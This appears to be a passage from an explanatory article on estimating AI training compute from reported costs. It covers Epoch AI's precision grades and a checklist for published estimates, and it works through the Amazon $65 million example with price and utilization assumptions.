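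The grades measure distance from the central value, not the full width of a range. The roughly 30-fold range for Altman's remark on GPT-4 extends a factor of about 5.5 on either side of its geometric mean, so it fits within the Likely grade rather than the Speculative one.

Epoch AI bases a model's grade on the least certain of three values: training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data. A model with well-documented hardware but an unknown size could therefore receive a low grade despite a good compute estimate. Epoch AI's method page gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, but its list of large models labels GPT-4's compute "low-precision", which seems to be the middle grade under another name.

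### What a published estimate should state

A reader should be able to repeat the calculation and change any input. That requires:

1. The dollar figure in its original words, with the speaker, the date and the question that prompted it.
2. Whether the developer recorded the cost or someone calculated it from a compute estimate.
3. The assumed scope, and the share assigned to the final training run.
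4. The price per chip-hour, its date, and whether it is a list price, a contract price or an ownership cost.
5. The chip, the number format and the peak rate without sparsity.
6. The utilization, and whether it includes time lost to faults.
7. A central estimate and a 90% interval for each scenario, with the probability of each if the estimator is willing to give one.
8. Any check that doesn't depend on the cost, such as a count from parameters and tokens.

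One or two significant figures are enough. An estimate of "1.708 × 10²⁵ FLOP" suggests a precision that no conversion from dollars can have.

Suppose an estimator knew only that Amazon's model cost $65 million and was trained on A100s. Treating the $65 million as the cost of the final run and assuming 40% utilization, they would estimate 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a contract price of $1.71 per A100-hour, or 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a list price of $4.10. Allowing for a factor of 1.5 error each in price and utilization gives a combined uncertainty of a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. The true value, 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls within the list-price range of 4.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ but below the contract-price range, which starts at 9.6 × 10²⁴.
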